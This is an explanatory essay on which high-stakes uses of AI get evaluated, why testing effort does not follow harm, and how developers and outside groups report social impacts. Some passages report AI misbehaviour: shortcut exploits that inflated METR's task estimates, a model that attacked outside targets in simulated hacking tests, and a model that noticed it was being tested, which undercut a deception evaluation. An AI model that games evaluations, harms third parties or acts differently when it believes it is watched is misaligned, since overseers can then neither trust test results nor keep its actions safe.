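# Which High-Stakes Uses of AI Get Evaluated, and Which Are Neglected

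## What an AI evaluation is, and how neglect can be measured

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of an AI model or system's abilities, failures or effects. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, regulators rely on the results to decide which models need closer oversight, and buyers use them to choose between products. People now use AI systems for medical, legal, financial and emotional problems as well as programming and office work. Some of these uses have hundreds of evaluations, while others have almost none.

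Software belongs to the first group. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found 291 benchmarks for software work that had appeared before June 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

A patient in northern Nigeria who has taken tuberculosis drugs for two months and feels well might ask a chatbot in Hausa whether to stop. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early is a major cause of resistance to rifampicin, one of the main drugs. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on that question and eleven others about tuberculosis, malaria and sickle cell disease, each in English and in Hausa. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers from 2 (correct) down to −1 (actively harmful). Five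 small models of a kind that can run offline averaged 1.57 in English. In Hausa they averaged −0.03 by one grader's scores and 0.18 by the other's. A large commercial model from Google's Gemini family fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, yet the researchers knew of no earlier study that had checked such small models' medical answers in an African language against national treatment guidelines.

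The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues searched the academic libraries systematically for software benchmarks, while the Hausa claim is based on what one research team knew. Still, the difference in search effort alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Drug advice is a high-stakes use, meaning that a wrong or manipulative output can seriously damage health, liberty, money, rights or safety. Drug advice in Hausa is probably also a long-tail use, one of many uses that each make up a small share of total use but together may affect many people. Software can be high-stakes too, since hospitals and banks depend on code, so the 291 benchmarks alone do not show that effort is misplaced.

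### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation needs a task, access to a model, a way of scoring and a report. DoseBench, a small benchmark on over-the-counter painkillers, illustrates all four. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions, mostly from Reddit posts, in which adults asked whether they could take more paracetamol or ibuprofen. Two annotators used the dosing limits on the packet to label each question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and agreed on 222 of them. The researchers ran five models with public weights themselves and reached three others through OpenAI's paid interface. They asked every question five times and took the most common answer.

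The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same accuracy (53.0% and 54.3%), but Qwen2.5-14B wrongly approved 14.0% of the forbidden doses and GPT-4o-mini wrongly approved 48.2%. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden this difference, which should matter most to a patient.

Guidance on these choices is recent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing institutes, published its first in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) tells evaluators to decide the purpose of a test first, then define the "construct", the ability or behaviour they want to measure, and only then choose tasks and settings. It also warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine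 can score. This affects which uses get evaluated, because a computer can check whether a program works, but someone with clinical knowledge has to read an answer about stopping tuberculosis drugs, or at least write the rules for marking it.

Access is more complicated for agents, systems that use tools over many steps, because the result depends on the software around the model and on how long it may run. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which a text budget ten times larger raised performance on hacking tasks by up to 59%. Scores can also overstate ability. The nonprofit METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut.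 OpenAI therefore wants reports to state the claim under test, the exact system, the budget and the checks for such distortions.

The word "evaluation" has no settled meaning. NAAIMES uses it for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call that a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. The wider sense is more useful for studying neglect, because a clinical trial or a study of complaints can also show what a system does.

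### Before release and in use

Most benchmarks test a model before or shortly after its release. But people mostly use a product, which combines the model, the trained component, with instructions, tools, filters and a user interface. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes three ways of testing an application. In model testing, evaluators send it a prepared list of prompts. In red teaming, human testers try to make it break its rules. In field testing, evaluators study what happens when people use it in realistic settings.

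Different testing methods can give different results for the same application. In a NIST pilot that scored risk from 0 to 10, a meal-planning application scored 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing, while a travel planner scored 0.72 in model testing and 2.36 in field testing. The field testers worked from set scenarios, so the pilot did not observe ordinary users with their own problems.

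Such observation is rare in research. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) classified more than 125 evaluation papers. They put 57% under benchmarking and 3.2% under real-world impact, which covers studies that measure what a system changes when people work with it. They chose the papers for variety, so the percentages are only a rough guide. They give plausible reasons for the shortage. Trials with people raise ethical and practical difficulties, and they are so slow that a newer model may be out before the results are.

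### Who runs the tests

A first-party evaluation is one that the model's own developer runs. The results usually appear in a system card (also called a model card), the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that adopters commonly rely on these results instead of running their own tests. If a system card does not cover a use, the organisation that deploys the model for that use may well have no test results for it.

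A test run by anyone other than the developer is a third-party evaluation, whether or not the developer pays for it or gives access, so these evaluations can be less independent than the term may suggest. Some third parties are paid contractors. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. METR and other specialist groups test models before release, sometimes with access to the model's written reasoning. Other third parties are university researchers, such as those who built DoseBench. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as having institutes in NAAIMES, with Kenya the only African member.

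Journalists also test AI systems, typically by asking a consumer chatbot questions and having experts judge the answers. They do not need the developer's permission, and they test the product that the public gets, but their tests are seldom large enough to give precise error rates.

Hospitals, banks and public offices that deploy AI can also test it themselves. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method to help organisations build tests for their own purposes. A hospital that tries out a tool before buying it has little reason to publish the results, so there could be much more of this testing than the public record suggests.

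### Neglected by what yardstick

To call a use neglected is to say that it gets less testing than it should, and that requires some standard for how much it should get. A simple measure is the coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = (the use's share of all tests) ÷ (the use's share of the yardstick)

The yardstick can be how often people use AI for something, how much paid work it involves, or its expected harm (number of exposures × chance of harm in each × severity). A ratio of 1 means that testing is in proportion to the yardstick, and a ratio far below 1 is a coverage gap.

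Here is an invented example with 100 public tests.

| Use | Share of tests | Share of conversations | Share of working hours | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medication advice | 10% | 4% | 2% | 40% |
| Everything else | 30% | 66% | 93% | 40% |

Medication advice has a coverage ratio of 2.5 by conversations (10 ÷ 4) and 5 by working hours, so it looks over-tested. By expected harm, the ratio is 0.25, and the same ten tests look seriously inadequate. Software's ratio is above 1 on all three measures, at 2, 12 and 3. A company that wants to satisfy its typical user has reason to look at conversations, and a health ministry has reason to look at harm. Harm is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Researchers can estimate shares of use and work from chat logs and employment statistics, but the chance of harm is often what the missing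 test would have measured.

The ratio measures how evaluators divide their effort, not whether they do enough in total. If they doubled every kind of test, no ratio would change. The average of the ratios, weighted by the yardstick, is always 1, so at least one use will fall below 1 unless effort is exactly proportional to the yardstick.

It also depends on how finely the list of uses is divided. Suppose all ten medication tests are in English. Medication advice in Hausa then has a ratio of zero by any measure, although medication advice as a whole has a ratio of 2.5 when measured by conversations. The Hausa results suggest dividing the list by type of system too, since a good score for a large commercial model would not have shown how well the small ones performed.

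Counting tests is also a problem because a simple count gives each test equal weight, regardless of its size. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that 262 physicians helped to build, contains 5,000 conversations, while the Hausa study has twelve questions in each language.

### Four situations that look like neglect

A use may seem neglected because no test exists, because a test exists but its owner has not published it, because the published test is weak, or because nobody acts on a good test. The coverage ratio does not separate these cases. If it counts public tests, it treats an unpublished test as nonexistent and gives weak and ignored tests full credit.

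The usual evidence that no test exists is a literature search that found none, but the search may have missed one. The result also depends heavily on how narrowly the searcher defines the use. *RxSafeBench* (2025) claimed to be the first comprehensive benchmark for medication safety in language models. About seven months later, Kousar and colleagues cited it and four other medication or medical safety benchmarks, but found none that tested whether models approve over-the-counter doses that break the dosing rules. Interviews can provide evidence that searches cannot, because staff may know which tests their company chose not to run. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". They interviewed ten people, too few to estimate how common this is.

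Contracts give some evidence of unpublished tests. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts it has released require its written approval before an assessor publishes work based on unreleased models. Some secrecy has a good reason. Canada's AI safety institute, for example, argues for openness in general but would withhold test questions on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Whatever the reason for the secrecy, a researcher who only counts papers and system cards cannot tell whether a test was kept secret or never run. Finding out takes interviews, leaked or court-ordered documents, or an inspector with a right to see the files.

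Evidence that a test is weak comes from examining the test itself. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found widespread gaps in construct validity, the grounds for believing that a benchmark measures what its makers say it does. Experiments can measure how much a flaw in a test affects scores. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, compared models' scores on machine-translated questions before and after bilingual medical experts corrected the wording. On the multiple-choice and sentence-comparison tasks, the corrections changed scores by an average of 5.8 percentage points in Zulu and 3.8 in Swahili, raising some and lowering others. The experts had rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, so a quick quality check would not have revealed the problem.

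By this standard, drug advice in Hausa has moved from having no known test to having a weak one. The two graders in the study by Gabriel and colleagues agreed poorly on which answers were harmful (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Either 38% or 25% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, depending on how the graders' disagreements are settled. The gap between the small models and the large one is more reliable, since both graders found it.

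The best evidence that someone acted on a good test would be a dated result, a change to the product and a second test. Public records rarely include all three. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits tests by the US and British government institutes with "concrete improvements" to the company's systems, but this is a developer's account of its own conduct. The evidence is firmer for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released. Outside reviewers recommended changes to its risk testing, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it rejected the rest.

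France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask in advance what decision a result would inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The small models that give drug advice in Hausa are already on people's own machines, where their developers cannot easily correct them. The Hausa study therefore makes a recommendation about procurement, advising against relying on models below the frontier for clinical guidance in a language in which nobody has evaluated that class of model.

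## Economic theory: why testing effort does not follow harm

A developer deciding whether to pay for a test has reason to compare the cost with its own gain (the private return), which is usually only part of the gain to everyone (the social return). If the private return were always a tenth of the social return, developers would test too little, but they would still start where testing prevents the most harm. Testing effort stops following harm when that fraction differs between uses, or when some tests cost much more than others.

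### A worked example

Suppose a developer could run two tests, X and Y, and would fix any faults it found. The figures are invented.

| Per year | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $10 million | $2 million |
| Developer's share of that harm | 5% | 80% |
| Developer's saving | $0.5 million | $1.6 million |
| Cost of the test | $1 million | $1 million |
| Developer's net gain | −$0.5 million | $0.6 million |
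| Society's net gain | $9 million | $1 million |

The developer runs only test Y, although society would gain nine times as much from test X. In general, a test that costs c and prevents harm H benefits society when H > c. The developer runs it when s × H > c, where s is the share of the harm it would bear. The developer therefore runs X only if s is above 10%, and Y only if s is above 50%.

The share can be small for several reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when it falls on third parties. People whose faces appear in AI-made sexual images, for example, suffer harm that the developer does not. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adds that even paying customers give a company little reason to make a product safer if they cannot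 find out how safe it is. Companies often have a much stronger incentive to prevent faulty code, because customers notice when their programs crash and can switch to another supplier.

### Changing liability and customer demand

Legal liability can raise the developer's share of the harm. If courts made the developer pay another 10% of the harm from X, its share would rise to 15% and testing would save it $1.5 million, so it would run the test. Liability for part of the harm is enough, as long as the developer's saving covers the cost of testing.

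A cap on liability can undo this. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) analyses a firm that can never owe more than a fixed sum, lower than the damage its product may do. If the developer could lose at most $0.8 million over X, it would not spend $1 million on the test, even if the law held it responsible for the full $10 million.

The developer may also not know its share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, since developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. Courts may settle some of this uncertainty. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. If such suits raise the losses that companies expect, they could change what developers test even before a court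 rules.

Customer demand can have the same effect with no change in the law or in the harm from each use. Suppose a hospital group offers a contract worth $0.6 million in profit if the developer runs test X. The developer's return rises to $1.1 million, so it runs the test. If customers for Y became more forgiving and the developer's share there fell to 40%, it would save only $0.8 million by testing Y and would drop that test.

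Buyers can only ask for what they know about, which is often benchmark scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 40 monthly rounds. The simulated benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than customers' needs do, and give too little to communication early in a run and to safety later. These scores affect which developer customers choose and where funders put their money, so developers have a reason to work on whatever raises scores. The simulation shows how such an imbalance could persist, but it is not evidence that real benchmarks have one, because the customers' needs were set by hand.

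### Results that rivals can use free

A published benchmark is a public good, because other developers can use it without paying and their use takes nothing away from its maker. Suppose a test costs $1 million and detects a fault that occurs in five developers' models. Publishing it would save each developer $0.5 million, or $2.5 million in total, but none of them would pay for the test alone.

Esposito and Zhang (2026) formalize this in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Society gains from further investment in a benchmark until the value of the last improvement equals its cost. A private producer who captures only a fraction α of that value stops earlier, when α times the value equals the cost. This result depends on the assumption that α is below 1. They do not measure α, which may vary widely between uses.

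On its own, the argument predicts too few public benchmarks for every use, which fits poorly with the 291 for software. Benchmark makers must be getting something else in return. For a company, this may be influence. Esposito and Zhang show that when scores affect sales or regulation, firms gain by steering benchmarks towards what their own models do well. Firms can do this just by choosing which tasks to include, without falsifying anything.

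Academics are rewarded for publications and citations. Every developer that releases a model can report its score on a general reasoning benchmark, but few laboratories will be interested in a Hausa test of tuberculosis advice, however useful it is to a health ministry. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluations tend to focus on the most prominent models, and Dave and colleagues cite earlier research showing that benchmark use is concentrated on a few datasets. Career rewards are a plausible cause, but researchers also have a good scientific reason to reuse datasets, which is that it makes their results comparable.

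### Results that a company may not want

A bad test result can cost a company customers or strengthen a lawsuit against it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines how this risk affects a firm that can pay to learn how harmful its product is.

Here is an invented case that fits their model. Ten potential customers value a product at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10. The product costs nothing to make. It does each buyer either no harm or $4 of harm, with equal odds, and the firm is not liable. If the firm sets the most profitable price, it earns:

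- $25 if buyers know that the product is harmless
- $9 if buyers know that it does $4 of harm
- $16 if nobody knows, so that buyers expect $2 of harm

If the law requires firms to disclose what they find, a firm earns an average of $17 if it tests (halfway between $25 and $9) and $16 if it doesn't, so it will pay at most $1 for the test.

If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Buyers distrust a silent firm, but they cannot tell whether it hid a bad result or never tested. If 40% of firms test, a silent firm earns about $14. A firm that tests then has an even chance of earning $25 or $14, so the test is worth about $5.50 to it.

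By Polinsky and Shavell's measure, the test is worth $2 to society. The firm values it at less than that when disclosure is compulsory and at more when disclosure is voluntary. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, also found that voluntary disclosure creates too much incentive to gather information. The theory therefore predicts that companies will test less where they cannot hide a bad result, not that they will avoid every test that might embarrass them.

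Only some forms of liability change this. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for all harm however careful it was, buyers no longer need to worry about the risk and the disclosure rule makes no difference. Under negligence, where only careless firms pay, Polinsky and Shavell's conclusions are essentially the same as with no liability. Their model assumes that buyers draw sensible conclusions when a firm discloses nothing, which may not be true of people choosing a chatbot.

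Work on AI companies describes similar pressures. Strauss, Moure and colleagues argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that companies may avoid studying or publicising findings that could hurt sales or bring stricter regulation, and that releasing data on deployed systems may expose them to liability. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that companies could make their own tests too easy, and that outside evaluators may do the same if companies prefer to work with lenient ones. Evaluators who test a model without an invitation risk losing access to it or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). These are mostly arguments about incentives, and they don't establish how often companies drop a test for such reasons.

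### The low cost of checkable answers

The examples so far assume that every test costs $1 million. If a program could mark the answers in test X and the cost fell to $0.4 million, the developer would run it even if it bore only 5% of the harm. A developer may therefore run a test despite a weak incentive if marking is cheap, or skip it despite a fairly strong incentive if marking is expensive.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on a similar comparison, between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. They expect the cost of automation to fall much faster because verification takes human time. Some tasks then become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and companies may still profit from automating them unchecked. If so, people may widely adopt the uses that are hardest to test before anyone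 has tested them.

Catalini and colleagues say that the first popular AI products clustered where people can verify output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Chat fits only partly, because a user can see in seconds whether an answer is fluent and relevant, but not whether advice about a drug is correct.

Pay records analysed by Esposito and Zhang give some evidence on the cost of expert judgement. They cover over 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals on the platform micro1. These people earned more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. Micro1 supplies such experts, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that they are scarce. A pay difference of this size seems too small to explain why one use of AI has hundreds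 of benchmarks and another has almost none. The number of expert hours a test needs probably matters more than the hourly rate.

### The five factors in "Brainrot"

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, apply several of these ideas to two risks that they consider overlooked: that people lose skills by relying on AI, and that they become addicted to it. They searched by keyword through the documentation of seven model families and the papers of leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 concerned threats to users' cognitive or mental health. They suggest five reasons for current priorities:

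- Regulatory compliance: breaking the law can bring fines or exclusion from a market, so companies give priority to risks that the law covers, such as discrimination.
- Corporate incentives: companies want users to trust a product and feel comfortable with it, which gives them a reason to reduce false or offensive answers.
- Tangibility: an evaluator can identify violent content in a single output, while a loss of skill is hard to detect in its early stages.
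- Low-hanging fruit: researchers who need publications, and companies that want to show progress, choose problems for which data and methods already exist.
- Academic research capture: industry has the money, computing power and talent, so university research follows its direction.

Chalkidis and Søgaard call the list "heavily based on our perception" and leave studying the effect of each factor to future work. Their keyword counts are evidence of a pattern of attention, not of its cause. The factors also overlap, because tangible risks are often easy to study.

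One of their findings suggests that tangibility alone does not determine which areas get studied most. Information hazards are one of the two most studied areas, yet they include factual errors, which they say can be hard to identify and may take elaborate fact-checking. Companies' need for users' trust may explain this attention better than tangibility does.

Later in the paper they raise a problem that may be more serious than any of the five. An obvious remedy for over-reliance is to encourage people to use the product less, which costs the developer revenue. Suppose fixing the fault found by test X would lose the developer $0.6 million in subscriptions. The fix saves it only $0.5 million, so it would have no financial reason to run the test even if the test were free.

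### Why the mismatch may be smaller

Concern for its reputation can lead a company to test heavily even when no law requires it. A scandal may cost the company more than the harm that caused it, so its effective share of the harm is above 100%. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests that public safety or fairness scores could add to this pressure by letting users choose between services. But the pressure only applies to faults that somebody discovers, and discovering them may require the test that nobody ran. Competition can also reduce testing, because a developer that delays a release to test more may lose customers to a faster rival.

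Companies that deploy AI for a particular purpose may be better placed to test it than the model's developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to several competing firms. Accidents cost those firms money, while the developer gains from a safer model only by charging higher fees. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may invest too little because it has to bargain for its share of the gain. It invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry if the firms also invest, bargaining power is equal, and the developer charges subscription fees, under one plausible assumption about how well its data transfer.

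The transfer setting also shows why deployers may have an advantage. In Tsoy's model, n examples of the developer's safety data are worth n^ρ examples of a firm's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 general examples are worth 100 from the firm's own work. Tsoy models safety investment in general, of which testing is one part, and leaves out catastrophic risk (possible harm to very many people at once).

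Theory is less clear on whether regulators should target deployers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak safety rules imposed only on specialist firms can make products less safe. Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to the other model, which has simpler costs and does not explicitly include competition or bargaining. Many uses also have no specialist deployer. For example, a patient who asks a general chatbot about tuberculosis drugs is using the developer's product directly.

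A use may also need fewer tests of its own if general tests predict how well a model handles it. In the Hausa study, English scores were a fair guide for the large commercial model but not for the small ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed similar. A developer that relies on general tests therefore needs at least a small test in the specific use to check that they predict performance there.

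### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on outsiders | Developers seldom test uses whose victims are not customers, and test them more when liability rises | Heavy voluntary testing of such uses |
| Tests are public goods | Companies keep costly tests private, and public ones depend on grants or joint funding | Companies often pay for and publish tests that help rivals equally |
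| Bad results create exposure | Companies test less where they must disclose, and mostly publish good news where they need not | Companies regularly publish damaging results that they could have hidden |
| Buyers ask for some tests | Testing follows paid business use more closely than free personal use | Personal uses get as much testing as business uses of similar size |
| Checkable answers are cheap to mark | Within a field, tests favour tasks with definite answers, and cheaper marking brings new tests | Tests that need expert marking are just as common |
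| Academics gain from general benchmarks | Local tests are scarce even among researchers without industry ties | Local tests bring as many publications and citations |
| Specialist deployers do the testing | Uses with specialist products get more tests than similar uses of general chatbots | Specialist products reach users equally untested |
| General tests transfer | Narrow tests rank models much as general tests do | Models with similar general scores differ widely in narrow uses |

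We can't tell most of these explanations apart by looking at software, because it has paying customers, checkable answers and academic prestige all at once. Over-the-counter painkillers are a more informative case. Dosing limits make answers about them fairly easy to check, but no known benchmark tested forbidden doses before DoseBench, so checkable answers were evidently not enough to get this use tested early.

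Tests for catastrophic risk are harder for the theory to explain. They can require scarce experts, and most of the harm would fall on people who are not the developer's customers, so a developer that compared only its own costs and savings would run few of them. Yet Chalkidis and Søgaard found that developers' documents have paid growing attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats over the past two years. If developers test heavily for these risks as well as discussing them, then regulation, reputation, funders' priorities or their staff's convictions must be outweighing the ordinary commercial return.

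## Evaluation reports: what developers and outsiders test

If developers bear only part of the harm their models cause, we would expect them to leave some kinds of harm untested, and their publications are the obvious place to check. Reuel and colleagues compared the reports that accompanied 186 model releases with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They concluded that developers publish little about their models' effects on society and that outsiders publish far more detail. The first conclusion is well supported. Outsiders do publish more detail, but the headline averages make the difference look about twice as large as it is.

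### What the study counted

Between July and October 2025, the researchers gathered the technical reports, system cards, blog posts and press releases published with each model. The sources published after a model's release were mainly academic papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models by score). Outsiders alone produced 211 of these later sources, and developers alone produced 17. In the other 20, a developer reported results for both its own model and other companies' models.

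Sixteen volunteers with AI research backgrounds scored these documents on seven kinds of social impact. A document got 0 on a topic it did not mention, 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand or repeat the test. For environmental impact and financial cost, a developer could get 1 just by stating which chips it used or how long they ran, since a reader could make an estimate from that. Two people independently scored 390 of the items and gave the same score to 85% of them, so the scoring seems fairly reliable.

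First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The topics differed widely in how much attention they got:

| Topic | Release reports that mention it | Entries from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content (hate speech, violence, cultural offence) | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 386 |
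| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Labour conditions of data workers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

An entry is one result for one model on one topic, so a paper that compares six models can produce six entries. Sensitive content makes up just over half of the outsiders' entries.

None of the seven topics is a use of AI. Reuel and colleagues deliberately studied models apart from any application, so a developer that had tested medical advice thoroughly but published nothing on these topics would score zero. Their figures are direct evidence about which kinds of harm are neglected, but only indirect evidence about which uses are.

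### How silence widens the difference

Each release report received a score on all seven topics, with a zero for any topic it left out. Outsiders were scored only on the topics they tested, so a university group that studied bias but not privacy got a score for bias and no score, rather than a zero, for privacy.

Of the 1,302 scores for release reports (186 reports × 7 topics), 873 are zeros, given because the report said nothing on the topic. Release reports alone average about 0.56. The published average of 0.77 apparently includes the developers' later reports, which tend to be fuller. Without the zeros, release reports average about 1.7, and the gap with the outsiders' average of 2.64 shrinks from 2.1 points to just under 1. So developers explain their tests less fully than outsiders, but much of the measured difference comes from topics on which they reported no tests.

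The same study includes a regression that adjusts for the year, the country, the type of organisation and whether the model is open. After these adjustments, first-party reports still have less detail on six of the topics. Labour conditions can't be compared because outsiders have no entries on them. However, the regression appears to use the same zeros, so it does not remove the problem.

Two other choices favour the outsiders. First, the search for outside papers kept only peer-reviewed work. The team added some papers by hand, but the data would still exclude most newspaper tests of chatbots, which might have scored 1 or 2. Reviewers normally insist that authors describe their methods, which nobody requires in a press release. Second, the outsiders' average gives most weight to the topics they test most. Their entries on the financial costs of models from Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and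 DeepSeek average only 1.0, but are too few to lower the overall figure much.

Whether an unreported result should count as zero depends on how the score is used. Zero is right for someone choosing a model, who learns nothing about privacy from a report that omits it. It is too harsh as a measure of how carefully developers test, because a developer may have run a test without publishing the result. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing the model. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, appeared six to eighteen months after release.

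### What the scores leave out

A score of 3 means that a report describes a test fully, not that the test is good. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. A paper could fully describe a benchmark that counts a tasteless joke and a dangerous instruction as equal failures.

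A developer's score also depends on which topics a study covers. Anthropic averaged 0.51 in the study by Reuel and colleagues, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 1.30 for Google. Yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of model documentation, described Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 as the most granular of those from five leading developers. The two findings are compatible because the Claude card goes into hacking tests, attempts by the model to cheat its training, and the model's possible welfare, none of which is among the seven topics in the study by Reuel and colleagues.

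The study also excludes tests that outside bodies such as UK AISI and METR run with developers' cooperation, because these mostly concern other dangers, such as biosecurity. Its "third parties" are therefore largely researchers working without the developer's help, and its results provide little evidence of how well anyone tests for catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates what a scale that measures detail leaves out. UK AISI put the model in simulated hacking challenges where an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions against outside targets, such as inserting harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception,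 had three days with a near-final version. It found little misbehaviour, but the model often remarked in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model either way. Apollo's test was weak, but the report of it is candid and would get full marks for detail.

### The fall in environmental reporting, and the low of mid-2025

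Developers used to report much more about the environmental impact of their models. Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores for this reporting, weighted by the number of models, average 1.71 for 2022, 0.58 for 2023, 0.65 for 2024 and 0.23 for the first three quarters of 2025.

Some of this fall may come from a change in which developers were releasing models. The 2022 average covers only 17 models, and a few developers with unusually detailed environmental reports, such as Meta, strongly influenced it. But individual companies also began reporting in less detail. Meta, for example, gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models but only vague remarks for the latest release in the study.

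A lack of methods is unlikely to explain the decline in environmental reporting, since developers had already reported these impacts. The decline could reflect embarrassment about energy use, commercial secrecy, or both. A developer gets at least 1 for naming its chips and how long they ran, so one that scores zero did not disclose even that information, which rivals would also like to have.

Among quarters with more than one model, reporting on the seven topics together was lowest in the second quarter of 2025, when 22 models averaged 0.28. This fits news reports from the time. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promising at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. When the card came out, Fortune reported that experts found it meagre and had similar complaints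 about Meta's card for Llama 4. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

In the third quarter the average rose to 0.66, the highest since early 2024. Bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36 and privacy from 0 to 0.64. Environmental reporting fell again, from 0.27 to 0.18, and labour conditions stayed at zero. One quarter with 11 models is weak evidence of a trend, because a single developer going from reporting nothing on a topic to reporting in full detail would have raised that topic's average by 0.27.

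### The reasons that developers give

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in the field about why developers report some topics and not others, which counts alone cannot show. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. Seven were in the United States. The researchers found them through professional contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking for an explanation. The answers are informed guesses, and some concern companies where the interviewees did not work.

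One company employee named adoption, business metrics and regulation as the usual reasons for running a test. A second mentioned legal compliance and wanting to know how much risk the company was taking on. Another said it takes a long time to design a good test where none exists, and someone at a non-profit said there were too few people to do the work.

A university researcher said sensitive content gets priority because companies fear for their reputation and already manage offensive output as a corporate risk. Bias and unequal performance seem less likely to cause a scandal. A start-up employee said sensitive content gets priority because it is easier to define and measure. Both explanations fit the table.

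Environmental costs help to separate two explanations for what developers report: ease of measurement and fear for their reputation. Developers had measured these costs before, so if ease of measurement were the reason, we would expect them to keep reporting them. An employee of another company said that firms had gone quiet because the environment had become a touchy subject and they did not want to look bad. If that is right, fear for their reputation leads firms both to test more for offensive output and to report less about emissions.

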